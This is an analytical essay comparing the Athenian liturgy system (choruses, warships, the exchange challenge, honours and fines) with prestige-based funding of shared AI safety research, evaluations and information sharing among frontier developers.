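# Prestige as a way to fund shared AI safety work, compared with the Athenian liturgies

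## What Athens asked its rich to pay for, and what AI developers are asked to share

A liturgy (Greek *leitourgia*) was a public service that a rich Athenian organised and paid for. In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, one man might train, feed and dress a chorus for a drama festival, while another kept a warship in service for a year. Some volunteered, and officials appointed the rest. Those who spent freely could win a prize, the thanks of the people and a more sympathetic hearing from a jury. The Greeks called the ambition to win public recognition for serving the city *philotimia*, or love of honour.

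Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar funding problem. When one of them pays for research on making AI systems safe, or for a test that detects dangerous abilities, the result can protect people who use other companies' models, but the company that paid bears the whole cost. Much of this work is voluntary, and a good reputation is one of the things a company gets in return. Athens is a useful comparison because it relied on reputation for most of two centuries, and always backed it with courts and fines.

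### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it.

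The figures in the entry's worked example fit the streetlight well enough. Suppose the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each neighbour. If Sally pays, Bob gains 25 by splitting the bill with her and 100 by refusing. If she doesn't pay, he loses 50 by paying alone and nothing by refusing. Bob therefore does better by refusing whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so the street stays dark even though both would have preferred to split the cost.

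Two ways out of this problem matter here. One is for someone to want the good enough to buy it alone. If the light were worth 200 to Bob, he would pay the full 150 and let Sally enjoy it. The other is to reward paying or penalise refusing, and the Athenians did both. With these figures, an honour that Bob values at more than 75, or a fine of more than 75 for refusing, makes paying his better choice whatever Sally does.

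Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays for its safety work but cannot capture all the benefit, so they expect markets to supply too little of it. They also discuss the eager payer, whom economists call a "privileged group", though they have powerful states in mind. A very large developer might be in the same position for some kinds of research. Its contributions would then be evidence of self-interest and would provide little evidence about prestige.

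### The liturgies

Canevaro (2018), in *What was the law of Leptines' really about?*, treats liturgies as a form of taxation that left those who paid it an unusual amount of choice. The wealthiest had to serve, but they had some discretion over how much to spend. Many liturgies were run as contests, which pushed spending up.

Most liturgies belonged to festivals. The grandest was the choregia, which meant paying for and training a chorus for a festival contest. Other men paid for teams of torch racers or gave a banquet for their tribe, one of the ten groups into which Athens divided its citizens. Rich resident foreigners could perform most festival liturgies too. The historian J. K. Davies, whose count Canevaro repeats, found at least 97 liturgies in an ordinary year and 118 in years of the Great Panathenaea, which Athens held for Athena every fourth year.

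Pritchard (2018), in *Les dépenses publiques dans l'Athènes démocratique*, reconstructs that festival's budget for the 380s BC, which included 45 liturgies: ten torch-race teams, ten boat crews, nine troupes of armed dancers, six choruses that danced in a ring, and ten teams in a contest of manly bearing. Together the liturgies cost 7 talents and 2,000 drachmas (a talent was 6,000 drachmas, or about 26 kilograms of silver). The treasury paid 12 and a half talents, and Attic farmers supplied prize olive oil worth more than 5 talents. At the City Dionysia, the great drama festival, private men paid a little over 15 and a half talents and the state a little over 13. Private money therefore covered about half the cost of the two biggest festivals.

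The trierarchy was a liturgy reserved for citizens, in which a trierarch maintained, and usually commanded, a warship for a year. The ship was a trireme, a galley with a crew of 200. According to Pritchard (2018), in *Public Finance and War in Ancient Greece*, the state paid the crew and the trierarch paid the other running costs, about a talent. At the usual rate of a drachma a day, 200 men cost a talent every month, so over a full eight-month sailing season the treasury would spend eight talents on wages for each ship, compared with the trierarch's one. The division was probably less tidy than this. The orator Demosthenes, in *Against Meidias* (translated 1935), told a jury that when he was young he and a partner had paid all the expenses and found the crew as well, but he was arguing against an enemy and had good reason to make his own service look large.

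The fullest list of prices comes from another court speech, *Defense Against A Charge Of Taking Bribes* (translated 1930), which the speechwriter Lysias wrote around 403 BC for an unnamed client. In it, the client lists what he had spent on the city since coming of age. The right-hand column below converts the sums into years of a skilled worker's pay, assuming a drachma a day and 300 days of work a year. The conversion is rough because the evidence for wages is patchy.

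| Service | Drachmas | Years of a skilled worker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ring chorus, Little Panathenaea | 300 | 1 |
| Armed dancers, Great Panathenaea | 800 | under 3 |
| Torch race, festival of Prometheus | 1,200 | 4 |
| Comic chorus, with dedication | 1,600 | over 5 |
| Men's chorus, Thargelia | 2,000 | almost 7 |
| Tragic chorus | 3,000 | 10 |
| Men's chorus, Dionysia, with victory tripod | 5,000 | almost 17 |
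| Warship, average of seven years | about 5,100 | about 17 |

These figures come from a defendant who wanted the jury's goodwill, and he said himself that he could have met his legal obligations for less than a quarter of the amount. It is hard to know how far to discount them. Four of the five unit costs in Pritchard's budget for the Great Panathenaea match this man's figures exactly, which suggests that the modern estimate relies heavily on his account and may be too high. The warship figure has better support, since Demosthenes also gives a talent as the price rich men paid to contract out the job.

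Canevaro puts the number of men liable for liturgies at around 1,200 out of some 30,000 citizens, or 4 per cent. Some historians argue for only 300, which he finds implausible. A pool that small would have been hard to run, because a man who had performed a festival liturgy was exempt the following year and a trierarch was exempt for two. Davies reckons that nobody with less than three talents of property ever served, and that anybody with more than four could expect to. Historians also dispute whether Athens ever wrote such a threshold down. A warship costing a talent could take a quarter of everything owned by a man near the bottom of the group.

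Liturgies were also only one of the city's sources of money. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1919), has the statesman Pericles assure the Athenians in 431 BC that about 600 talents a year were coming in from the allies, and that another 6,000 in coin were stored on the Acropolis. The city also collected customs duties, a sales tax, a poll tax on resident foreigners, court fees and rents from the silver mines, and Pritchard puts the state's whole income at about 1,000 talents. A windfall from the mines paid for the great fleet of the 480s. In wartime the city could also levy the eisphora, a tax on the property of wealthier Athenians. Defeat in 404 ended the allies' tribute, and by the mid-350s, after another lost war, revenue was down to 130 talents a year. It later recovered, but in the bad years the city had much less to add to what the liturgists gave.

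The trierarch's contribution was useful because the city had already built the hull and was paying the rowers from its treasury. For the comparison with AI, Athens is therefore much better evidence of what honour can add to a public budget than of what it can do without one.

### What counts as a shared AI safety good

Shared AI safety goods are safety research, evaluations, tools and testing capacity that help the public and developers other than the firm that pays for them. The term covers more than what economists call public goods, and the main examples fall into different economic categories.

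Published alignment research is the closest to a pure public good. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and once a method is published, anyone can use it without leaving less for others. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work often overlaps with work on making models more capable, so publishing a paper may give away knowledge that a developer wants to keep for commercial reasons or a government wants to keep for military ones.

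Open evaluation tools, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, are similar because a hundred laboratories can run the same free software at once. Blomquist and colleagues add that such tools, unlike a stable climate, are things people make and have to maintain. I expect free riding to be worst for maintenance, since everyone can use a tool whether or not they help repair it.

Independent testing capacity belongs on the list because the safety it produces benefits everyone. The capacity itself consists of skilled people, computing power and access to models. A team that spends this month on one company's model is not available for another's, and a company can refuse testers access. Blomquist and colleagues accordingly class expertise and institutional capacity as things that can be used up and that some parties can be kept from using. A trireme, likewise, could only be in one place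 at a time, but the fleet protected everyone in Attica.

Incident and threat information is harder to classify because its category depends on who receives it. A developer that finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, can publish it, tell a regulator, or tell its competitors in private. Publishing it would also inform attackers. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the largest developers support, describe incident reporting as a one-way flow from industry to an authority after the event. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since described voluntary briefings to governments about new capabilities or early test results.

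When competitors share information privately, they create a club good, which many can use at once but only members can access. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the six member firms in testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks among the things members have shared under the agreement.

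There is a decent argument for the club. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing with other laboratories that they would never approve for publication. The same commenter notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how anyone enforces it. And outsiders are numerous. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is any university. What the six tell one another may well make the public safer, but a firm's contribution to the club should go in a different column from its contribution to everyone. (Athens had its own club goods. The man who gave a tribal banquet fed a tenth of the citizens.)

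A firm's safety work on its own product is a separate category. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or monitoring it for misuse, benefits people who never pay for it, just as a beekeeper's bees benefit the orchard next door by pollinating it (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the firm would do much of this work anyway because of its customers and its own liability, and a competitor cannot use the result. If the firm publishes the method behind its safety filter, the method becomes a shared good, though the filter itself still belongs to the firm. A company's total spending on "safety" is therefore a very poor measure of how much it gives to others.

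### Four things to test

The question of whether prestige could fund shared AI safety goods covers several different jobs. Athens handled these through different arrangements, so it helps to consider them separately.

1. **Finding the payers.** Athenian officials went largely by a man's reputation for wealth. An appointee who thought they had picked the wrong man could use the exchange challenge (*antidosis*), naming someone richer who then had to take the liturgy, swap estates or go to court. Frontier developers are few and easy to name. How much each ought to give is a harder matter.

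2. **Rewarding them.** Honour needs an audience that can tell a generous contribution from a mean one. Thousands of Athenians watched the choruses compete. Far fewer people can judge whether a piece of safety research is any good.

3. **Compelling the unwilling.** Some rich men did not care enough about honour to pay for it, and the city had legal means of dealing with them. The Forum's sharing arrangement, by contrast, is voluntary by the Frontier Model Forum's own description in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

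4. **Directing money to the right goods.** This is easy to overlook, because in Athens the liturgist had so little say in it. As Pritchard describes, the citizen assembly could add a festival by decree, and it voted on whether to build warships and how many. The liturgist's freedom lay mostly in how lavishly he did a job that others had chosen. A developer that funds shared safety work out of goodwill generally picks the job as well, and the job that brings it the most credit may not be the one that most needs doing.

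## How Athens found its payers without a settled list

Athenian officials had no tax returns, so they relied on reputation to choose who would fund a chorus or a warship. They depended on the men they chose to point out anyone richer. Most of the procedure therefore dealt with what happened after officials made their first choice.

### From volunteer to courtroom

Some Athenians volunteered for warships, and others gave up the rest period that earlier service had earned them (Gabrielsen 2026, *Fleet Dispatches in Fourth-Century BC Athens*). Officials filled the remaining places by appointment.

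The archon, a magistrate who held office for a year, appointed payers for the great festivals. According to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* (chapter 56), he began his term by proclaiming that everyone would keep, until it ended, whatever they had owned before it started. He then chose three of the richest men in Athens to pay for the tragic choruses. Archons had once chosen five more men for the comedies, but by the time of the treatise, in the 320s BC, the tribes named those men and the payers for the men's and boys' choruses. A tribe was more likely than the archon to know who its rich members were, though it had some 3,000 citizens, too many for all of them to know one another.

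The generals were responsible for finding payers for the warships. In chapter 61 Aristotle gives the job to one of the ten generals, who nominated the trierarchs, arranged exchanges of property between them and brought their disputes to court. This was a late arrangement, as Gabrielsen explains, and the whole board of generals had earlier been responsible. The specialist general's title refers to the symmories, the groups among which the city had by then divided the cost of the fleet.

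A man who did not want to perform a liturgy could ask the archon for an exemption on the grounds that he had already performed the same one, was still within the rest period after a similar one, or was the wrong age (anyone paying for a boys' chorus had to be over forty). Canevaro adds that orphans, heiresses and people granted exemption as an honour were also exempt. Each exemption left fewer people to do the work. Around 356 BC, when war had reduced their number further, the politician Leptines carried a law cancelling the honorary exemptions. Demosthenes spoke against it and expected Leptines to argue that liturgies were falling on "poor men", though Cecchet observes in *Tax Evaders in Classical Athens?* that these men owned at least three talents each.

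A trierarch could also avoid serving in person by hiring a contractor to run the ship, while he kept the title and the legal responsibility. Two men who shared a ship paid 4,000 drachmas for this. Gabrielsen considers hiring a contractor cheaper and legally safer than fighting the appointment. The practice also let the city draw on the property of men too old to sail. The writer Isocrates performed a trierarchy when he was over eighty.

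Finally, the appointed man could bring an exchange challenge. If he and the man he named could not agree, the dispute went to court. *The Rhetoric of an Antidosis* (Apostolakis, 2006) describes a type of hearing with neither prosecutor nor defendant, in which the jurors decided only which of the two men would serve.

All this could happen quickly. A decree of 325/4 BC, which Gabrielsen uses to reconstruct the routine, sent a fleet to found a colony in the Adriatic. It set aside the second and fifth days of a month for 201 jurors to hear the trierarchs' disputes, and required the ships to be at the inspection pier before the tenth.

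### Whether anyone kept a list

Historians disagree about whether officials worked from a wealth roll, an official list of those who had to pay, based on a property threshold or an assessment. The argument is mainly about the trierarchy. According to Cecchet, J. K. Davies believes registers existed in central archives, while Stanley places them in the archives of the demes, the local districts of Attica. Gabrielsen believes there were no registers of trierarchs. Rohde holds that lists existed for other liturgies as well as for the trierarchy.

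Davies inferred the threshold of three to four talents from the fortunes of men who did and did not serve. No surviving law sets it. The same rough boundary would appear whether the city had a legal minimum or officials started with the richest men available each year and worked down until they had filled the places.

Canevaro cites a passage in Demosthenes' speech against Leptines that points to a minimum level of wealth, but he notes that most sources describe a man's wealth only as sufficient or insufficient. He thinks the likely rule was to appoint the wealthiest of those who were available and could afford it. The lack of a figure in most sources favours Gabrielsen's side, since speakers arguing about who should serve had good reason to quote an official minimum if one existed. But this is an argument from silence, and only a small part of what Athenians said in court survives.

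Cecchet thinks that people in a deme must have known who its rich men were, whether or not anyone wrote their names down. That would make the deme a sensible place to keep Stanley's local registers, but it also means that a deme could have managed without one. Apostolakis mentions a fifth-century decree from the deme of Ikarion that provides for exchanges of property in connection with the choregia. The decree is good evidence that demes handled such matters locally, but it reveals little about what records they kept.

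Rohde believes that the Athenians drew up lists of liturgists by the same procedure that Aristotle's treatise describes for cavalrymen. The comparison makes such lists plausible, because it shows that the city had the administrative skill to produce them. But the treatise describes the 320s, after the city had reorganised the trierarchy.

The claim that Athens had "no roll" is safe only in a fairly narrow sense. Nothing proves that the city had a permanent, citywide list settling who had to perform liturgies before the naval reform of 358/7 BC. Athenians certainly kept other lists. Cecchet notes that official lists of eisphora payers are well documented, and after the reform there was a body of 1,200 men liable for the trierarchy. Officials presumably also recorded each year's appointees, if only to check the next year's claims of exemption. There is least evidence for a valuation of everybody's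 property, which a record of appointees would not have provided.

### Would a fixed threshold have done harm?

Some historians doubt that Athens set a wealth threshold, arguing that one would have turned a gift into an obligation and left the city short of payers whenever fortunes shrank.

The first half of this argument is weak. A man whom the archon appointed was already obliged to serve, with or without a threshold. A threshold would have settled only whether he served, and he could still choose to do so generously. Lysias's client, who boasted of spending more than four times what the law required, could have made the same boast under a fixed rule. Competition also continued after Athens had a defined body of payers. The decree of 325/4 still offered gold wreaths to the first three trierarchs who brought their ships to the pier, and Gabrielsen quotes its reference to their *philotimia*.

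However, a threshold might have reduced the credit payers received. Cecchet shows that speakers in court liked to present their liturgies as voluntary gifts. This was easier when nobody could point to a figure that made the service compulsory.

The point about shrinking fortunes is better, and an example with invented numbers helps to show how strong it is. Suppose that 1,200 men own at least four talents, and that 400 of them own less than five and a third. A war then destroys a quarter of every fortune. Under a fixed threshold of four talents, those 400 men drop out and the city has 800 left. If officials instead take the richest 1,200 men, the city still has all 1,200 and can keep its ships supplied, but the burden falls on smaller fortunes. A warship costing one talent now takes a third of the property of a man who had four talents before the war, when it would have taken a quarter.

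The Assembly could have achieved the same result by lowering the threshold to three talents, so the danger comes from failing to adjust the threshold in time.

Flexibility, if Athens had it, did not prevent shortages. In the naval record for 378/7 BC, more than half the fleet had no trierarch because nobody was available. This was partly because two men had been allowed to share a ship since about 407, so each shared ship needed two. Gabrielsen warns against treating the shortage as a disaster, since Athens founded a new naval league that year and defeated the Spartan fleet two years later. But the shortage shows that officials could run out of men even without a written threshold. The argument from shrinking fortunes explains why the Athenians might have avoided a threshold, but it is not evidence that they did.

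### An exchange challenge in numbers

The Athenians used the exchange challenge to improve on reputation as a guide to who was rich. Suppose the generals appoint Ariston, who owns five talents, to a warship that will cost him one. He names Bion, whom everyone believes to have nine. If Bion agrees to swap estates, Ariston takes over the larger property and performs the service himself. Bion's wealth may all be visible, or he may have hidden four talents of it. The table shows how many talents each man owns at the end, leaving aside honour and the cost of going to court.

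| Outcome | Ariston, if nothing is hidden | Bion, if nothing is hidden | Ariston, if Bion hides 4 | Bion, if he hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bion takes the ship | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| They swap and Ariston serves | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| The jury picks Bion | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| The jury picks Ariston | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

If Bion has hidden none of his wealth, Ariston should challenge him. Paying for the ship himself would leave Ariston with four talents, and the challenge will leave him with more unless the jury makes a mistake. Bion should refuse to swap estates, because the swap would cost him four talents and the ship only one. He can take the ship or go to court, where jurors who see both estates clearly will assign it to him. Either way, the richer man pays for the ship, and no official has to value either estate.

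Now suppose Bion has hidden four talents with a banker. His visible estate is worth five, the same as Ariston's, and his best choice is to accept the swap. He exchanges five talents for five and keeps the hidden four, which leaves him with nine. In court, the jury would compare two apparently equal estates, so he would have roughly an even chance of getting the ship and would end with eight and a half talents on average. After the swap, Ariston still has to pay for the ship and finishes with four talents, exactly as if he had never complained. His only good move is to find the hidden money, which would be worth at least a talent to him.

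Bion has to hide more than three talents before the swap becomes attractive, because taking the ship leaves him with eight, while swapping leaves him with Ariston's five plus whatever he has hidden. If he had hidden two, his visible seven talents would still have exceeded Ariston's five, and he would have done better to pay for the ship than to swap.

Economists call this kind of arrangement a screening mechanism because people's choices reveal something that an official cannot observe. The threat of a swap discourages false challenges. If Ariston named a man with only three talents, that man would accept the swap at once, and Ariston would have two talents left after paying for the ship. A jury could also learn something from the refusal that brought a case before it, since a man who refuses to swap probably believes that his own estate is larger.

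In its simplest form, the screening argument assumes that a trial costs nothing, that jurors want to reach the right answer, and that performing the liturgy brings no honour. If trials cost nothing, a rich man who has been challenged never gives in, because the jury might let him off, yet Gabrielsen says that some pairs settled privately and fairly quickly. Leaving out honour is a bigger simplification, since a man who wanted the credit could volunteer before anyone challenged him. The argument is best read as an account of how the city dealt with men who had already decided that the honour was not worth the money.

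The procedure also compared only two people. It could show that Bion was richer than Ariston, but a third man with fifteen talents paid nothing if nobody named him.

Kaiser (2007), in *The Athenian Trierarchy*, models volunteering and avoidance together as a game of asymmetric information, since a rich man knew his own estate better than the generals did. Kaiser judges the system by its efficiency, its feasibility and whether it balanced its budget, and these goals conflict. The game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Citizens volunteer in some equilibria and avoid service in others.

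A much simpler example than Kaiser's shows how this can happen. Suppose a ship costs one talent, the recognition for volunteering is worth half a talent, and a man who refuses while his peers volunteer loses standing worth three quarters of a talent. If the others volunteer, he loses half a talent by joining them and three quarters by refusing, so he joins. If the others all hide their money, he loses nothing by refusing and still loses half a talent by volunteering, so he hides his too. The men are equally rich and equally fond of honour in both cases. Stories of eager trierarchs from one decade are therefore poor evidence about the next, even if the law stayed the same.

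### Phaenippus and his debts

The fullest account of a real challenge is *Against Phaenippus* (translated 1939), a speech attributed to Demosthenes. Apostolakis thinks somebody else wrote it, possibly the litigant who delivered it, and dates the case to the late 320s. The unnamed speaker belonged to the Three Hundred, rich men who had to advance the war tax for everyone else and then recover it, a duty that counted as a liturgy. He said he had lost his money in silver mining and owed the state three talents, and he named a landowner called Phaenippus to take his place.

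The speaker named Phaenippus at a session the generals held in late summer. He then took friends and relatives to Phaenippus's farm as witnesses. They walked round it and found no mortgage pillars, the inscribed stones that marked land as security for a debt. He sealed the storerooms, posted guards, and told the donkey drivers to stop carrying timber away. In return, the speaker invited Phaenippus to inspect his property. Both men then had to swear an oath and exchange inventories within three days.

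By the speaker's account, Phaenippus broke the seals, removed grain and wine, sold timber worth more than half a talent and produced his inventory a month late. The inventory listed debts of over three talents that he had not mentioned during the inspection. Demosthenes has the speaker ask the jury why these creditors had appeared only now and call witnesses to show that Phaenippus had already repaid one of them. Apostolakis finds it suspicious that the debts were about as large as what the speaker owed the state, and thinks Phaenippus may have arranged some of the loans with friendly lenders after the inspection.

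The speaker may have been hiding things too. The law let both parties leave silver mines out of their inventories, and Apostolakis suspects that the speaker had invested in mining partly for that reason. Phaenippus complained that the speaker's inventory was incomplete, and Apostolakis thinks the complaint was probably justified, because the exemption does not seem to have covered workshops above ground. The speaker also promised the jury a list of his past services but never gave one.

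Even the farm was hard to value. Witnesses had walked around it, but the speaker gave only the length of its boundary, more than forty stades (about eight kilometres), and not its area. One modern scholar calculated 390 hectares from this. Apostolakis accepts a much more irregular shape on hilly ground, which reduces the area to 56 hectares at most. Scholars with time and maps have thus disagreed by a factor of seven. The jurors had no land registry or income returns, and had to decide after hearing two speeches. Their verdict has not survived, but Davies guesses that the speaker lost, because no Phaenippus appears among the known trierarchs of the following years.

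In this case a list already existed, so lists and challenges were not simply alternatives. The speaker wanted the jury to put Phaenippus on the list in his place, and said that the law provided for exchanges every year because few people stay rich indefinitely. A challenge could correct an outdated list as well as substitute for a missing one, so we can't infer from the procedure whether Athens had a wealth roll.

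### Wealth that nobody could see

The Greeks distinguished between visible property, above all land, and invisible property such as cash. A reputation for wealth reflected visible property reasonably well but was a poor guide to invisible property. In one speech that Cecchet discusses, the litigant Apollodorus accuses a man named Stephanus of using a bank to hide his fortune and escape liturgies. He points out that Stephanus had given his daughter a dowry of 100 minae, more than one and a half talents, yet had never performed the smallest public service. Hiding wealth this way worked best for people willing to live modestly.

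Another way to avoid liturgies was to sell land. The orator Aeschines says that the father of his enemy Timarchus sold an estate at Cephisia, another piece of land and two workshops at the silver mines because he feared liturgies. Cecchet is cautious about such stories, because a man might also sell land to raise cash for a profitable investment, and an accuser would call that evasion too. She doubts that many sold to avoid service, since land was scarce in Attica and owning it brought prestige. People who wanted to be thought rich had to keep some of their property visible, which made them easier to appoint.

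The same motive worked against the claim of poverty. In Aristophanes' comedy *The Frogs*, staged in 405 BC, the dead playwright Aeschylus complains that rich men now dress in rags and plead poverty to avoid paying for warships. The joke depended on the audience recognising such men, but it is weak evidence of how many there were. Court speeches are also weak evidence of numbers, because evading one's duties was a standard charge against a rich opponent, though they are good evidence of which methods jurors found believable. An exchange challenge between AI firms would have a similar weakness wherever a firm could keep resources off its books.

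### How common challenges were

Matthew Christ, who has written the main studies of how Athenians avoided liturgies, believes that challenges were frequent. Apostolakis reads *Against Phaenippus* as support for Christ's view that most of the elite served reluctantly. Gabrielsen accepts that some rich men tried to avoid the trierarchy, but he calls Christ's arguments about frequency "at best speculative". No source gives the total number of challenges, and nobody knows what proportion the parties settled privately before reaching a jury.

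The question affects how well the whole system appears to have worked. Demosthenes complained in 351 BC that the Athenians waited for bad news before appointing trierarchs, then dealt with their challenges, and so arrived too late. Pritchard accepts this as a fair description of the navy until 340. In that year Demosthenes moved most of the cost of the fleet onto the richest men, which Pritchard thinks made challenges rarer. Gabrielsen replies that the reform could just as well have increased them, since the richest men now had more to escape. He also notes that Demosthenes was promoting his own plans for the navy and so had reason to make the existing arrangements look bad.

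Gabrielsen has the stronger argument about delay. The timetable of 325/4 allowed only two days for hearings, and a court could not have heard very many cases in that time. But the timetable dates from after the reform, so it cannot rule out longer queues earlier. The evidence does not show whether challenges were common or rare. Archons and generals handled them as part of their regular duties, which suggests that they expected some every year, but they could have had a procedure for challenges even if few were made.

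Private settlements also don't reliably show which man was richer, because the one who gave way was sometimes the poorer one. Demosthenes took on a trierarchy as a young man after someone challenged him while he was trying to sue the guardians who had stolen his inheritance. Cecchet quotes his later statement that he mortgaged his house and everything he owned to pay for it. He said he did this because he wanted to get his case into court.

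## What moved rich Athenians to pay: honours, courtroom gratitude and penalties

Demosthenes took on that warship for the sake of a lawsuit. Other rich men said they served out of *philotimia* (love of honour), which was an awkward thing to say of oneself. *The Civic Virtue of philotimia* (Aloumpi 2018) traces the word through court speeches and public decrees from 430 to 320 BC. Aristotle used it to praise a man who wanted honour more than most people do, and to blame one who wanted it more than he should. On its own, the word could equally describe the men who had overthrown the democracy in 411 BC. Speakers who claimed the quality therefore tended to say who had benefited, by speaking of philotimia "towards you" or "towards the city".

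### Who gave the honours

Rich Athenians received honour from several sources, including the judges of festival contests. At the Dionysia, the city held a chorus contest and gave the man who funded the winning chorus a bronze tripod, a three-legged cauldron. He then paid to set it up as a monument where people would see it. Lysias's client included this expense in the cost of his winning chorus.

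The Council and the Assembly voted decrees of praise and gold crowns, which a herald might announce at a festival. Demes voted honours too. The oldest surviving inscription to use a philotimia word is a deme's decree of about 360 BC for a priest who had fitted out a temple, according to Aloumpi. The Assembly's first surviving use of the word for an Athenian citizen dates from 343/2, when it honoured Phanodemus for his work on the Council. Many later decrees also honour officials, including a superintendent of the water supply. These are better evidence of how Athens encouraged its officials than of what it offered men who paid for choruses.

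The decrees were openly intended to encourage others. In Attic Inscriptions Online's *Five decrees honouring Herakleides of Salamis*, the Council proposes a gold crown worth 500 drachmas for a foreign grain trader, "so that others may also show love of honour". Several historians connect such language with Athens' shortage of money after the war of 357–355. The city began to advertise its gratitude more systematically in the years that followed.

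The city could show gratitude cheaply. In a speech of 355 that Aloumpi discusses, Demosthenes argues that a small crown carries as much honour as a large one, whereas gold plate has to be big to impress anyone. But some honours did cost the city money. Athens gave the admiral Conon a bronze statue and an exemption from festival liturgies, and such exemptions could pass to a man's descendants, so the city lost future contributions from the families it honoured. When Demosthenes attacked Leptines' law against these exemptions, he said it was better for a few undeserving men to enjoy honours than for the city to have none to offer. His argument about incentives is reasonable up to a point, but honours stop distinguishing the people who receive them if anybody can get one.

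Historians disagree about how much political standing a man gained by paying for liturgies. J. K. Davies thinks that liturgies helped men into office, but Paul Millett sees no direct link between liturgies and political power by the end of the fifth century. Men chosen for office first had to pass a public scrutiny of their character, however, and a good record of service was clearly useful there, as it was to anyone facing a jury.

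### Ten talents and a bribery charge

The best example is the client of Lysias who supplied so many of the prices given earlier. He stood to lose his property if the jury convicted him. The sums Lysias gives him for the previous nine years or so add up as follows:

| What he paid for | Drachmas | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Warships, for seven years | 36,000 | 57% |
| Nine festival choruses and teams, four of which won | 16,100 | 25% |
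| Two payments of war tax | 7,000 | 11% |
| Sacred missions, processions and similar duties | 3,000 | 5% |
| A trireme race at Cape Sunium, which he won | 1,500 | 2% |
| **Total** | **63,600** | **100%** |

The total is more than ten and a half talents, or about 212 years of a skilled worker's pay. That is over two and a half times Davies's upper threshold of four talents.

He said the law required less than a quarter of the total, and a quarter comes to 15,900 drachmas. Cecchet notes, following the historian Peter Liddel, that he meant legal requirements in general, not a particular law. As a rough check, if he had taken the two-year rest after each trierarchy, he would have served three times in those seven years. At his own rate of spending, the three ships would have cost about 15,400 drachmas, almost the whole quarter, before he paid any war tax or hired any dancers.

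He could have run the ships more cheaply. Gabrielsen cites another trierarch of the period who averaged only 2,666 drachmas a year. At that rate three ships would have cost 8,000, and the compulsory war tax of 7,000 would have brought the total to 15,000, leaving 900 for festivals. The claim looks more plausible if he meant to exclude the war tax. Otherwise it is true only of a man who had run cheap ships and done almost nothing else.

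There are other reasons to treat the speaker's totals with caution. As Cecchet points out, it was hard to invent a liturgy, because liturgists served in full view of magistrates and the public. Inflating its cost would have been much easier, since few jurors could have known what a man had paid his dancers. The speaker also had a political past to explain. Davies noticed that he named the year's chief magistrate for his other dated services, but passed quickly over a boys' chorus that belongs to 404/3, when a junta known as the Thirty ruled Athens. Davies also thinks that the speaker's father had supported the earlier oligarchy of 411, and that the son was spending heavily to win back the people's trust. His spending is therefore a poor guide to what a typical rich Athenian gave.

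He had better evidence of his skill as a trierarch than his accounts. He told the jury that Alcibiades, a commander he disliked, could have sailed on any ship but chose his. When the Athenians replaced their generals, the new ones argued over who would sail on it. He had hired the best pilot in Greece, and when the Spartans destroyed the fleet at Aegospotami in 405, he saved his own ship and one other, whose trierarch he called as a witness. Jurors who didn't know what a trireme cost could still judge his ship by the generals' wish to sail on it.

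In return he wanted *charis*, which means both a favour and the gratitude owed for it. He said he was asking only to keep what was his, not for a gift as others did. He gave the jurors two practical reasons to agree. The first was that ruining him would make the men who dodged their liturgies look sensible. The second was that officials were stealing the public revenues, so the fortunes of willing givers were the city's safest income, and he would go on spending his on the jurors if they left him rich.

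The argument treats an acquittal as an investment, but jurors who accepted it would have given generous men some licence to take bribes. Lysias has the speaker reply that he would have been mad to spend his inheritance "in the pursuit of distinction" and then sell the city out. The Greek for this phrase contains the earliest surviving use of a philotimia word by an Athenian orator. It comes near the end of the speech, after the speaker has described an orderly private life as the most demanding liturgy of all.

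Nobody knows whether the jury acquitted him. The speeches show that litigants thought gratitude was worth asking for, and in one modern count defendants mentioned their liturgies much more often than prosecutors did. But the speeches do not show how many verdicts gratitude changed. Millett calls the relationship "lop-sided", because the rich man had already paid and could only hope for a return. Davies takes nearly the opposite view, that jurors who felt bound to repay the rich were submitting to the power of wealth.

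### Three wreaths and a fine

The Assembly combined honour with force in its decree of 325/4 BC, which sent a fleet to the Adriatic. According to Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about colonising expedition to the Adriatic*, the first three trierarchs to reach the jetty ready to sail were to receive gold wreaths worth 500, 300 and 200 drachmas. The Council's herald was to announce the winners at the Thargelia, a festival of Apollo.

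The festival fell about four weeks after the deadline for the ships. If the fleet left promptly, the winners were probably at sea when the herald read out their names, but their neighbours, families and future jurors would still have heard the announcement.

Anyone, "whether official or private citizen", who failed to do what the decree required would owe 10,000 drachmas to the goddess Athena. The official who scrutinised accounts had to impose the fine or owe the money himself. The Council was to sit on the jetty until the fleet had left, and to punish disorderly trierarchs under the existing laws. If the Council supervised the work well, it could receive a crown worth 1,000 drachmas, as much as the three trierarchs' wreaths together.

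Gabrielsen reads the 10,000-drachma fine as the penalty for trierarchs who missed the deadline. The wording is broad enough for this, although the separate clause about disorderly trierarchs suggests that some offences may have carried smaller fines. The fine was almost twice the cost of an expensive trierarchy like the one Lysias's client paid for. The top wreath was worth less than a tenth of what such a trierarchy cost, so nobody could make money by winning.

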